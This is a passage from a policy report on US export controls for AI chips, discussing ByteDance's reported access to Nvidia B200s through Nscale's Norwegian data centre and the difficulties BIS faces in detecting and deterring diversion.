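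Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, used the chips at a Norwegian data centre run by the British cloud company Nscale. Nscale's customer on paper was Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, which supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock-market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

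Two thousand B200s have an aggregate TPP of about 72 million, six times the threshold. If the arrangement continues, Nscale will need a licence unless the exemption for commercial recommender systems applies. The exemption might apply because TikTok depends on such a system, but BIS would have to find out what ByteDance runs on the chips.

This customer was important enough to appear in a stock-market filing. A Chinese company renting 800 B200s through a subsidiary from a privately owned operator would also be well over the threshold, but might not appear in any public document. A server maker would be even less likely than the operator to learn of the arrangement, although the maker also needs a licence if it has the required knowledge.

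The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions or tighter licence requirements. These threats could persuade governments to inspect data centres that BIS cannot reach. But Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for the five countries it already singles out. Without a baseline, it will be hard to tell whether diversion has fallen.

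A sharp drop in overseas rentals might mean that Chinese customers have less computing power, or that they have moved to smaller operators below the threshold or to data centres in the United States. Tang and Tran warn that tighter limits on cloud access could also increase smuggling, as companies that can no longer rent chips try to buy them.
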